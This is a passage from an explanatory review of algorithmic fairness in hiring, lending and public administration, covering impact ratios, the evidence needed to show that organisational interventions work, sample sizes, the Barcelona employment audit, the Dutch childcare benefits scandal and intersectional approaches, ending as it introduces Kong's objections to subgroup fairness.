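# Assessing algorithmic fairness beyond the model: organisational and institutional interventions and the evidence for them

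## What is assessed, and what counts as evidence

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or sort people put some groups at a disadvantage, and of what to do about it. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to decide on loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. Much of the field's early work looked at the model, the program that turns data about a person into a score or a recommendation. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have argued that this focus is too narrow. People and institutions choose what the model predicts, who sees its scores and what happens next, and discrimination can enter at any of those points. These researchers recommend changes to organisations, such as more varied development teams, human review and outside audits. Whether such changes reduce discrimination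 has to be tested, and the answer depends on what researchers measure and what they compare it with.

### A hiring example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm. A vendor's model scores all 200 and recommends 50 men and 50 women. A recruiter reads the recommended files and shortlists 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The firm interviews them and hires 8 men and 6 women. The model, the staff who act on its scores and the rules they follow make up the *deployed system*.

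Real hiring often works this way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and scored their play. For the average position, it recommended 58 per cent of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest without human review. People do more of the work at Barcelona's public employment agency, which *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits. An analyst there searches a vendor's platform, builds the shortlist by hand and passes it to the employer.

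A *fairness metric* is a number that compares a model's outputs or errors between groups, and the same arithmetic can be applied to a recruiter's decisions. The simplest is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example, the recruiter shortlists 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, so the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The shortlist therefore fails, although the model alone passes with a ratio of 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00.

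A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign in US employment practice. The threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law at work. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, though they may excuse a difference that is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. This exception matters because, in the example, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in seven with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000. The ratio would still be a useful measure if the guidelines were withdrawn, which may happen. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law, and Law360's *EEOC Poised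 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

Other metrics take account of who was qualified. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) distinguishes demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive result, from equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison among qualified candidates only. If fewer of the women in the example had the required licence, the two metrics could give different results for the same shortlist. Measuring equal opportunity also requires a reliable record of who was qualified, and the Barcelona data contained no information on skills or experience.

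### Two kinds of intervention, three claims

A *model-level intervention* changes the data, training or output of a model to make it fairer. The vendor might give successful women more weight in the training data, or train the model under a constraint that keeps its recommendation rates for men and women close. A *process-level intervention* changes the people, procedures, rules or institutions that build, use or oversee the model. The employer might make the recruiter rate every file against written criteria, or have a second person check each shortlist before it goes out. Across the two cases in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), the suggested process-level remedies converged on a small set that included explicit accountability, independent review and structured evaluation.

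Writers who favour process-level interventions tend to run together three claims:

1. Fairness metrics computed on a model are not enough to judge whether a deployed system is fair.
2. Changes to the model are not enough to make a deployed system fair.
3. Process-level interventions reduce discrimination.

The claim about judging has good support. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that Galdón-Clavell could not distinguish from chance. Yet analysts shortlisted women for full-time jobs at 0.76 times the men's rate. Auditors of hiring tools give the general reason in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025): a model's metrics may show who ranked high, but not who got an offer. The pymetrics records are a weaker case than they first appear. Over all applications, the model recommended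 Black applicants at 0.90 times the rate of white applicants, comfortably above the threshold, while 10.6 per cent of individual positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. But the same metric exposed the problem when computed for each position, so a closer look at the model would have been enough to find it.

Those records bear more directly on the claim that changing the model is not enough, since pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use and disparities still appeared. *FairSelect* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data and a real clinical task, and likewise found that applying one does not reliably make a model more equitable. Such methods can still help, however. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compared two adjustments to the output of medical risk models on synthetic patients. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group narrowed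 the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, while recalibrating the scores for each group narrowed it in only 19.

The claim that process-level interventions reduce discrimination is different because it is causal, and evidence about the limits of models cannot establish it. If the employer in the example responds to the ratio of 0.75 by sending the recruiter on a training day, and the recruiter goes on shortlisting exactly as before, the training has achieved nothing, even though the model's metrics missed the problem and no change to the model would have fixed it. Adding a second reviewer who shares the recruiter's preferences might even lower the ratio to 0.70. The problem might also start with a job advertisement that discourages qualified women from applying, which neither a fairer model nor a fairer recruiter would fix.

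Bano and Zowghi (2026) argue that technical fixes are not enough because much bias originates outside the model. They support this with a simulated recruitment exercise, in which two AI models favoured male software engineers, and with a review of reported incidents. They then propose teaching engineers social science, involving affected groups, and making someone accountable for risk. These may all be good ideas, but the article cites no case in which an organisation adopted one and discrimination fell.

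*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop chaired by David Parkes and Rakesh Vohra, already pointed out that a fair output does not guarantee fair decisions unless the decision-maker strictly follows it. It also noted a "paucity of work" measuring how automated decisions affected outcomes in any domain.

### What would show that an intervention worked

To show that written shortlisting criteria reduced discrimination, an employer needs a measured outcome for applicants, a comparison group, and a reason to attribute any difference between the groups to the criteria.

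Outcomes are what happened to people, such as who reached the shortlist and who got the job. The number of recruiters trained and the number of assessments on file are not outcomes in this sense. It is also useful to report each group's rate as well as the ratio between groups, because the ratio can improve without any group benefiting. If a recruiter cuts the number of men on a shortlist from 40 to 30 and keeps the number of women at 30, the ratio of women to men rises from 0.75 to 1.00, but no more women are shortlisted. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department allowed this kind of change. Meta could meet the agreed metric by delivering fewer ads to better-served groups, without making any group better off.

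The comparison group consists of similar applicants whom recruiters handled in the old way over the same period. Without one, an intervention can be credited with a change it didn't cause, as Barcelona's figures show. Between 2017 and 2022 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of any deliberate intervention. If the agency had trained its analysts in 2019, the training would now appear to have been very successful. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved, from about 18 to about 9 per cent, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The cause of the rest is unknown.

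Study designs differ mainly in the grounds they provide for attributing a change to the intervention. Randomised trials provide the strongest grounds. If the employer randomly chooses which vacancies use the written criteria, the two sets of vacancies differ at the start only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how much of a later difference chance would explain. But randomising may be unacceptable where the stakes are high, as the 2019 workshop report acknowledged, and a trial on paid volunteers reading invented files may be a poor guide to how recruiters fill real vacancies.

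In a natural experiment, an accident of timing, geography or rules determines who receives the intervention. For example, one office may adopt the criteria a year before another, or a law may take effect in only one city. A cut-off can also create groups to compare. If the employer sends every file that scores below 0.50 to a second reviewer, a researcher can compare applicants at 0.49 with applicants at 0.51, who should otherwise be nearly identical. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect of the review only for people near the cut-off. All natural experiments rest on the assumption that the groups would have fared alike without the intervention. Critics can probe this assumption but can seldom settle whether it holds.

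A simple before-and-after comparison has no comparison group, so it can't separate the intervention's effect from other changes, as the Barcelona case shows. If the outcome doesn't change, the comparison can still rule out a large immediate effect, provided nothing else was offsetting it.

An audit ranks lower for this purpose because it usually measures a disparity at one time or over one period, without comparing places that had the intervention with places that did not. Galdón-Clavell states that the Barcelona audit cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Interviews rank last, although they can reveal what staff do and why, which selection rates cannot. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), for example, describes how financial institutions test for and mitigate discrimination in practice, but a compliance officer's description of a procedure does not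 measure its effect on borrowers.

This ranking applies only to the question of whether an intervention caused a change in outcomes. An audit of half a million records is more useful than a small trial for finding out whether a disparity exists.

Perceived fairness should be recorded separately from outcomes, because a courteous explanation could persuade every rejected woman in the example that the firm had treated her fairly without changing the ratio of 0.75. Perceptions still matter, since applicants who distrust a process may stay away from it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies, with over 25,000 observations, of what people think about the fairness of algorithmic decisions.

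### How many people a study needs

Even a well-designed trial can fail because it includes too few people, and in this field it usually will if the group of interest is small.

Suppose a trial compares selection rates for men and women, with and without the written criteria, and has n people in each of the four cells. The researcher computes the gap between men and women in each arm of the trial, then subtracts one gap from the other. The sampling variance of a selection rate p is p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.25/n when p is near 50 per cent. The four variances add, so the variance of the change in the gap is about 4 × 0.25/n, or 1/n.

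By convention a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time (the significance level) and should detect a real effect of the chosen size 80 per cent of the time (the power). These two choices contribute the constants 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a change of five percentage points, each cell then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1 / 0.05² ≈ 3,100 people,

or about 12,500 in all. Halving the effect to 2.5 points quadruples the numbers.

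*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding formula for a single gap between two groups. On the same assumptions, an audit needs about 1,570 people per group, or about 3,100 in total, to detect a gap of five points. Showing that an intervention changed a gap by five points therefore takes four times as many people as showing that a five-point gap exists. Metrics based on errors require still more people, because only some of those sampled count towards them. In the paper's example with US census data, comparing true positive rates (the share of real positives that a model correctly identifies) took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

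A very large comparison group only partly makes up for a small group. Even with an unlimited supply of men, whose two cells would then contribute no error, the number of women required falls only by half, to about 1,570 in each arm. Any study of a five-point change near 50 per cent selection therefore needs about 3,100 members of the smaller group.

Few employers have enough applicants for a trial to detect a five-point change for Black applicants. In data from pymetrics, a large vendor, the average position drew 2,404 applications, and 3.6 per cent of applicants reported that they were Black. That is about 86 people per position and, at 11 positions per employer, about 960 per employer over four years. Many applicants did not give their race. If they resembled those who did, the figure per employer would rise to about 2,400, which would still be too few even if the average client put all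 its vacancies into the trial.

Results are less reliable for smaller groups and for combinations of groups. These combinations matter to anyone who takes up intersectionality, the idea from Black feminist thought that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism interact. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule illustrates its required calculations with 2,571 imaginary applicants, divided by sex and by race or ethnicity. The largest group has 412 people, and the smallest, Native American or Alaska Native women, has 17. The tool selects 7 of those 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have made it 0.90. Real tests have the same problem. In one comparison in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), error rates by race for a diabetes dataset are based on 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other.

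Lower selection rates reduce the variance, but they also limit how large an effect can be. In Barcelona's records, analysts shortlisted 3.5 per cent of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, against 11.9 per cent of entries for men. If a trial had covered half of those 285 entries and its intervention had closed the gap completely, the trial would have had a little under an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the intervention had closed half the gap, which most organisations would count as a success, the chance would have been about one in three.

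These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every decision were independent. If the written criteria change some recruiters' habits a great deal and others' not at all, the study also needs enough recruiters. Having the same three recruiters assess a thousand more applicants would not make up for having too few recruiters.

Small studies can therefore miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. A trial with 200 people in each cell has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 20 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so "no significant effect" is little evidence that the intervention failed. A significant effect is likely to be overestimated, because only large estimates reach significance in a small trial. The practical remedy is to pool data across years or employers. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's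 guidelines already allow it to use results from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. But pooling can hide disparities in particular positions by averaging over many, as the pymetrics records showed.

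## Why a model that passes a fairness test can still produce unequal outcomes

A fairness test on a model covers one step in a longer process. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is an influential account of what researchers miss when they leave out the other steps.

### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists learn early to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, lets them use the same code to predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues argue that abstraction doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice. In their view, calling a model fair by itself is a category error.

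The *algorithmic frame* covers only a model's inputs, workings and outputs. (Selbst and colleagues use the term more narrowly, and use "data frame" when researchers start to question the inputs and labels, but neither frame extends beyond the model.) The *sociotechnical frame* also includes the people and institutions around the model. Researchers who ignore these people and institutions risk falling into five traps.

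The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor might promise that racial disparity in detention will stay below a given figure if a court uses its risk scores with certain thresholds. That result depends on judges following the scores. If a judge follows them only half the time, or departs from them more often for Black defendants, the vendor can't guarantee it.

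The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it was not built for. To a programmer, identifying good employees and identifying dangerous defendants are both classification problems, and the same code will run on either. But the assumptions behind a definition of fairness may hold in one setting and not the other, and even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can capture everything fairness means. An employer wastes an interview when a résumé screen wrongly passes an applicant, but a defendant may stay in jail when a bail tool wrongly labels them dangerous. No formula can determine which kind of error matters more. Under US discrimination law, a low impact ratio is also only the start of a case, because the employer's reasons matter too. The employer may then show that its test is related to the job, and the applicant may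 reply that the employer refused a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning a different model or practice that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity.

Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they forget that a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Judges who see a risk score every day may come to defer to it or resent it as an intrusion. A sentencing score that measures only dangerousness may also draw attention away from rehabilitation.

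Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged with non-violent crimes without using risk scores.

Selbst and colleagues give examples of the traps but do not measure how often each occurs. The formalism trap concerns what fairness means, and the solutionism trap concerns whether to build a model at all. Measurement could not settle either question, but it could test the framing trap's implication that rates that are equal in a model's output may become unequal later in the process.

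### How gaps multiply

Suppose a hiring process has three stages: a model, a recruiter and an interviewer. Among the applicants who reach each stage, women pass at 0.90 times the men's rate. Each stage meets the 0.80 threshold, but an applicant's chance of passing all three is the product of the three pass rates, so the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73. To keep the overall ratio at 0.80, three stages with equal ratios would each need at least 0.93, and seven would each need about 0.97. An employer who applies the same threshold separately at every stage therefore allows a larger overall gap the more stages there are.

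The gap can arise entirely from how people act on the model's recommendations. If the model recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and reviewers then reject 10 per cent of the recommended men and 30 per cent of the recommended women, 45 men and 35 women remain. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is then 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78.

Because the ratios multiply, a later stage with a ratio above 1.00 can also offset an earlier one below it. Human reviewers may provide that correction. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at a model's list of recommended candidates before searching the CV database, or ignore the list and search by hand. Recruiters working by hand produced lists that were fairer between men and women than the model's own.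 The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched. The study was not randomised. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so the study cannot establish that the combination caused the fairer lists. Jobindex also does not know who was hired, so the study cannot show whether hiring was fairer. The results still count against any general rule that people make a fair model's results less fair.

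The arithmetic does not depend on human prejudice either. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) applies the same stage-by-stage method to simulated hiring in which AI agents fill every role. One committee of agents screens the candidates, another makes the final decision, and the researchers measure the gap at each stage separately.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

A sequence of stages is the simplest case, but Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair systems can also produce an unfair result when they compete. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that two people who are alike for a given purpose have nearly the same chance of each result.

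Dwork and Ilvento's running example is online advertising, illustrated here with invented numbers. Two women are equally qualified for a job, and one has just had a baby. The employer's system bids to show each of them its job advertisement with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the new mother with probability 0.8 and for the other woman with probability 0.2, because new parents buy more. The seller wins whenever both advertisers bid. The new mother therefore sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10, and the other woman with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40. Each advertiser is fair by the standard appropriate to its own product, yet the new mother is only a quarter as likely to see the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for choosing the winner prevents such unfairness for every set of individually fair advertisers.

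A comparison of men and women could miss this. If the employer notices that few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general, it will reach more women without young children. The overall numbers will improve while mothers still don't see the advertisement. The employer may not know which women are mothers, since the law may forbid it to ask.

The platform can remedy this by picking one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser decide whether to use the slot. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each woman would see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. The drawback is that the platform shows fewer advertisements.

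Decisions that each look unfair can also combine to produce a nearly fair outcome. Suppose each of five colleges admits 50 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another, a ratio of 0.80. If the colleges decide independently, a student who applies to all five gets into at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 in the first group and 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92 in the second, a ratio of 0.95. Whether this is good enough depends on whether students mainly need a place at any college or at a particular one. The higher ratio also depends on the colleges deciding independently. If all five relied on the same model, a student rejected by one would tend to be rejected by the others.

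Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system does not safely support "either positive or negative conclusions" about the system's fairness. A vendor therefore cannot safely infer from a fair model that the system is fair, nor can a critic safely infer from a biased model that the system discriminates. Their theorems show that a system's fairness can differ from that of its components, but not how often this happens.

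### Hiding sex from the model but not from the manager

A common model-level intervention is to delete sex or race from the inputs. If an employer follows the scores automatically, deleting sex guarantees that a man and a woman whose other details are the same get the same result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) examines what happens when a person who starts with a false belief makes the final decision.

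Imagine a manager who believes that men score 10 points higher than otherwise similar women on a skills test, when the true gap is 2 points. A model that ignores sex gives the manager one average for men and women together. From this the manager learns how well such applicants do in general, but nothing about the difference between the sexes, and so goes on rating the men 10 points higher. A model that uses sex supplies two averages, and these pull the manager's belief towards the truth. In the simplest version of the theory, the gap in the manager's ratings is then, on average,

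(δ + kΔ) / (1 + k),

where δ is the believed gap, Δ is the true gap and k is the weight of the model's data relative to the manager's prior belief. If k is 3, the gap is (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4 points.

The manager's involvement therefore reverses the usual ranking of the two models. When decisions are automatic, the model that excludes sex produces a gap of 0, compared with 2 for the model that includes it. When the manager decides, the gap is 10 with the model that excludes sex and 4 with the other.

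The result holds only if the manager wants to be accurate, knows each applicant's sex, and is willing to change their mind. Better information would not stop a manager who simply prefers men from favouring them. An employer could also hide the applicant's sex from the manager, as Jobindex does when it masks names, photographs and gender, although other details in a CV may reveal it.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment, which the 2023 version of their paper reports as preliminary. In it, 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about how well strangers had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each stranger's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. The women in the data had done better than the men. Participants who saw averages that combined the sexes rated women lower than men, while those who saw separate averages rated the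 sexes about equally.

Simple prejudice does not seem to explain this, because participants rated men and women of the same age and education alike, even with the combined averages. They had apparently misjudged how education and test scores were related among women. The experiment therefore supports the prediction better than the explanation, and guessing strangers' test scores is quite different from deciding whom to hire.

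### Barcelona: locating a gap in a working system

In a formula, each stage has a known ratio. Galdón-Clavell, whose audit of Barcelona's public employment agency covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022, had far less to go on. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
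3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a vendor's recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst reads them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the decision.

Men and women fared about equally from registration to hiring. Women's share of hires was 1.7 percentage points below their share of registered candidates, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But shortlisting rates differed considerably by type of job.

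| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The process also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those for men, and there was such a gap within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4 per cent of women and 13.3 per cent of men. They shortlisted 10.3 per cent of Spanish candidates but only 5.8 per cent of candidates from other EU countries, though the agency's data did not include language skills or recognised qualifications.

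The figures do not quite establish Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit of the model alone would miss these gaps. The overall parity was in hires, which result from the whole process and not the model alone. Nobody could test the model separately, because neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching and ranking rules. The audit is strong evidence that an average can conceal large differences between kinds of job, but it cannot show that a fair model led to unequal shortlists, because nobody knows whether the model was fair. The evidence for the parity is also weak. The agency does not systematically collect results from employers, and a difference of 1.7 percentage points would have been statistically significant with more than about 3,300 hires on record.

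The gaps could have come from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. Analysts shortlisted candidates educated beyond secondary school about 40 per cent less often than those who had only finished secondary school, and most of these better-educated candidates were women. A preference against overqualified candidates could therefore have lowered the rate at which women were shortlisted without anyone considering sex. TalentClue also let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did, which keywords they used or why they rejected candidates.

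It is also unclear why the data contain nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Older people may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and the last would require no change to hiring.

For similar reasons, nobody can say why the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed so much between 2017 and 2022. Rates fell for both sexes, but that does not explain all of the narrowing, because the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose (from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, assuming similar numbers of men and women each year). The vendor may have changed its ranking, new analysts may have replaced old ones, or different people may have registered.

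Even a change in the mix of vacancies could narrow the gap. Women trailed men by 2.9 points in full-time jobs and led by 0.4 in part-time jobs. If full-time jobs fell from 90 to 50 per cent of entries for both sexes, the overall gap would shrink from about 2.5 points to 1.2 with no change in the analysts or the code. To choose between such explanations, the auditor would have needed records of searches, platform updates and candidates' qualifications, or a comparable agency where the suspected cause was absent.

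### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A ratio of selection rates also leaves out what happens to the people selected. Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model that the authorities adopted in 2013 to find applications likely to contain errors. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. When the model flagged parents, officials suspended their benefits and investigated them, without being able to see why they had received a high score.

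This discrimination was inside the model, and an ordinary test of its inputs or outputs could have found it. The repayment rules caused a different kind of harm. Officials could treat a family as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late contribution and demand immediate repayment of large sums, and some families lost their homes. Officials had an incentive to make these demands because the authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of the anti-fraud operation.

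Parents also had little chance of getting a mistake corrected. According to Amnesty International, officials consistently refused to explain their decisions to parents who asked what they had done wrong. The courts did not make up for this. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, had upheld judgments against the victims, and that the head of the Dutch Data Protection Authority accused the court of discrimination.

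Made-up figures help to separate the two harms. Suppose the model wrongly selects 4 per cent of non-Dutch parents and 2 per cent of Dutch parents, and each parent wrongly selected must repay €10,000. The average loss is €400 per non-Dutch parent and €200 per Dutch parent. Removing nationality might bring both selection rates to 3 per cent. Both groups would then lose €300 on average. The disparity would disappear, but the total harm would stay the same if the groups were equal in size. If officials instead kept the biased model and demanded only €500, the average losses would be €20 and €10. That would remove 95 per cent of the harm, but non-Dutch parents would still lose twice as much on average as Dutch parents.

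The real case was more complicated, partly because officials also discriminated outside the model. The Associated Press (2020) reported the data protection authority's finding that tax inspectors had used dual nationality when they assessed claims and pursued organised fraud. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes several dozen complaints that enforcement had been discriminatory as well as harsh. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authorities said that they had deleted the dual nationality data by mid-2020 and had stopped using it in the risk model before then. Neither change would have helped a parent already facing a demand. Amnesty International adds that the harsh policies more often affected people with low incomes, many of whom belonged to ethnic minorities. A selection that ignored nationality might therefore still have hurt minorities more.

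In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further than correcting the inputs and urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

### The case for working on the model

Intervening in the model is still worthwhile, because much bias comes from data and developers can reduce it there. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, explain that developers often cannot observe what they want to predict, so they use a substitute that is easier to record. An employer wants to know who is qualified but has only past hiring decisions, which may reflect recruiters' prejudices. A bank's fraud data contain only the transactions that analysts chose to inspect, so the data mostly confirm what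 the analysts already suspected. Developers can collect data differently or choose a better target, such as health need instead of the health-care costs that one US algorithm predicted.

Weerts and colleagues are more doubtful about simply forcing selection rates to be equal, because this does not identify which people the data misrepresent. They also point out that finding a better target takes evidence from outside the dataset, such as research on unequal access to health care. People repairing a model therefore have to look beyond the algorithmic frame to know what to repair.

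A model is also easier to inspect than a person. An auditor can run the same 10,000 applications through it twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and being audited does not change the model's output. Barcelona's analysts left nothing comparable to examine. A model should also be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cites a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill in which algorithmic résumé screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. It also notes that the theorems proving certain fairness criteria incompatible apply equally to decisions made entirely by people. At Jobindex, however, the model's lists were less fair than the recruiters', so neither models nor people are fairer in general. And models lose the advantage of easier inspection when a vendor keeps its model closed, as in Barcelona, or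 when officials cannot see what produced a score, as in the Netherlands.

The wide frame can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If everyone from the legislature to the software vendor contributed to an unfair outcome, each can blame the others, and a defect that one engineer could fix in an afternoon, such as the Dutch nationality input, may wait for a reform of the whole institution. Selbst and colleagues accept that a frame which included every person and thing around a model would lose the benefits of abstraction, and they suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. Measuring each stage separately also helps, because it shows who is responsible for each gap. When the model's ratio is 1.00 and the reviewers' is 0.78, the reviewers' manager has to answer for the difference.

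### Which claims survive

Fairness metrics computed on a model are not enough to judge a deployed system wherever people or rules come between the model's output and the result. A ratio of 1.00 in the model's output is compatible with almost any ratio in the final result, so fairness needs to be measured in more places. Galdón-Clavell found the gaps in Barcelona using ordinary selection rates, taken at the shortlist and broken down by type of job. Where an employer automatically rejects everyone the model does not recommend, the model's output is the outcome for those applicants, so metrics for each position come close to describing what happened to them at that stage.

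Changing the model is enough to make some deployed systems fair, but not others. If the later stages treat groups alike, correcting the model's selection rates also corrects the final ones. If they do not, a vendor could in principle adjust the model to compensate. For example, if reviewers reject 10 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women recommended to them, a model that recommends nine women for every seven men from equal numbers of applicants would bring the final ratio of selection rates to 1.00. This would probably be unlawful in the EU, since Weerts and colleagues report that the Court of Justice permits preference only between equally qualified candidates, and never automatically. Reviewers who noticed the extra women might also start rejecting more of them. An employer therefore needs to know which stage produces the gap to tell whether a better model would be enough.

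## Recommendations for an intersectional approach in organisations

An employer who has found the stage that produces a gap still needs to know which applicants it disadvantages. Most checks compare men with women and, separately, one racial group with another. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) explained how both comparisons can miss discrimination against Black women. She coined the word "intersectionality" for the way racism and sexism combine, and researchers have since turned the idea into advice for organisations that build or use AI.

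### The General Motors case

Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off staff by seniority in a later recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. A US district court ruled against the five in 1976. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended merging it with another race discrimination suit against the company. The women replied that this would defeat the purpose of their case, which was about discrimination against them as Black women. The court refused to let them combine the two claims because it feared opening a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes, governed only by "permutation and combination".

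Crenshaw argues that the court defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so the law protected Black women only when their experience matched that of one of these groups. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, but Crenshaw found no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason. Other courts, including a federal appeals court in 1980, did hold that the law protects Black women.

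Selection rates calculated separately by gender and race can hide a disadvantage at their intersection. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and shortlists 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The rate is 50 per cent for women and 55 per cent for men, an impact ratio of 0.91. The ratio of Black to white applicants' rates is also 0.91. Both ratios are above the 0.80 threshold, but Black women's rate is only 0.67 times that of white women and Black men, the most selected groups.

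### What Collins and Bilge add

Crenshaw and the activists before her wanted more than the obvious remedy of calculating the rate for every combination of groups. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group, described racial, sexual and class oppression as "interlocking" systems. Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge drew this tradition together in their book *Intersectionality*. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) summarise the book's six themes as social inequality, power, relationality (how categories and structures shape one another), social context, complexity and social justice.

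Examining power in a hiring system means asking who chose the shortlisting criteria and who can overrule them. Context matters because the same criterion can serve different purposes in different settings. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German test used in job placement. Language may be a real requirement for one job and a way of keeping migrants out of another. The approach also calls for researchers and developers to reflect on how their own position affects what they notice. Finally, it calls for them to act on the inequalities they document, since Collins and Bilge hold that analysis alone does not advance social justice.

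### Kong's objections to subgroup fairness

Computer scientists mostly took up the part of intersectionality they could calculate, *subgroup fairness*, which requires equal metrics across combinations of attributes such as race and sex. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) raises three objections to treating subgroup fairness as intersectionality.

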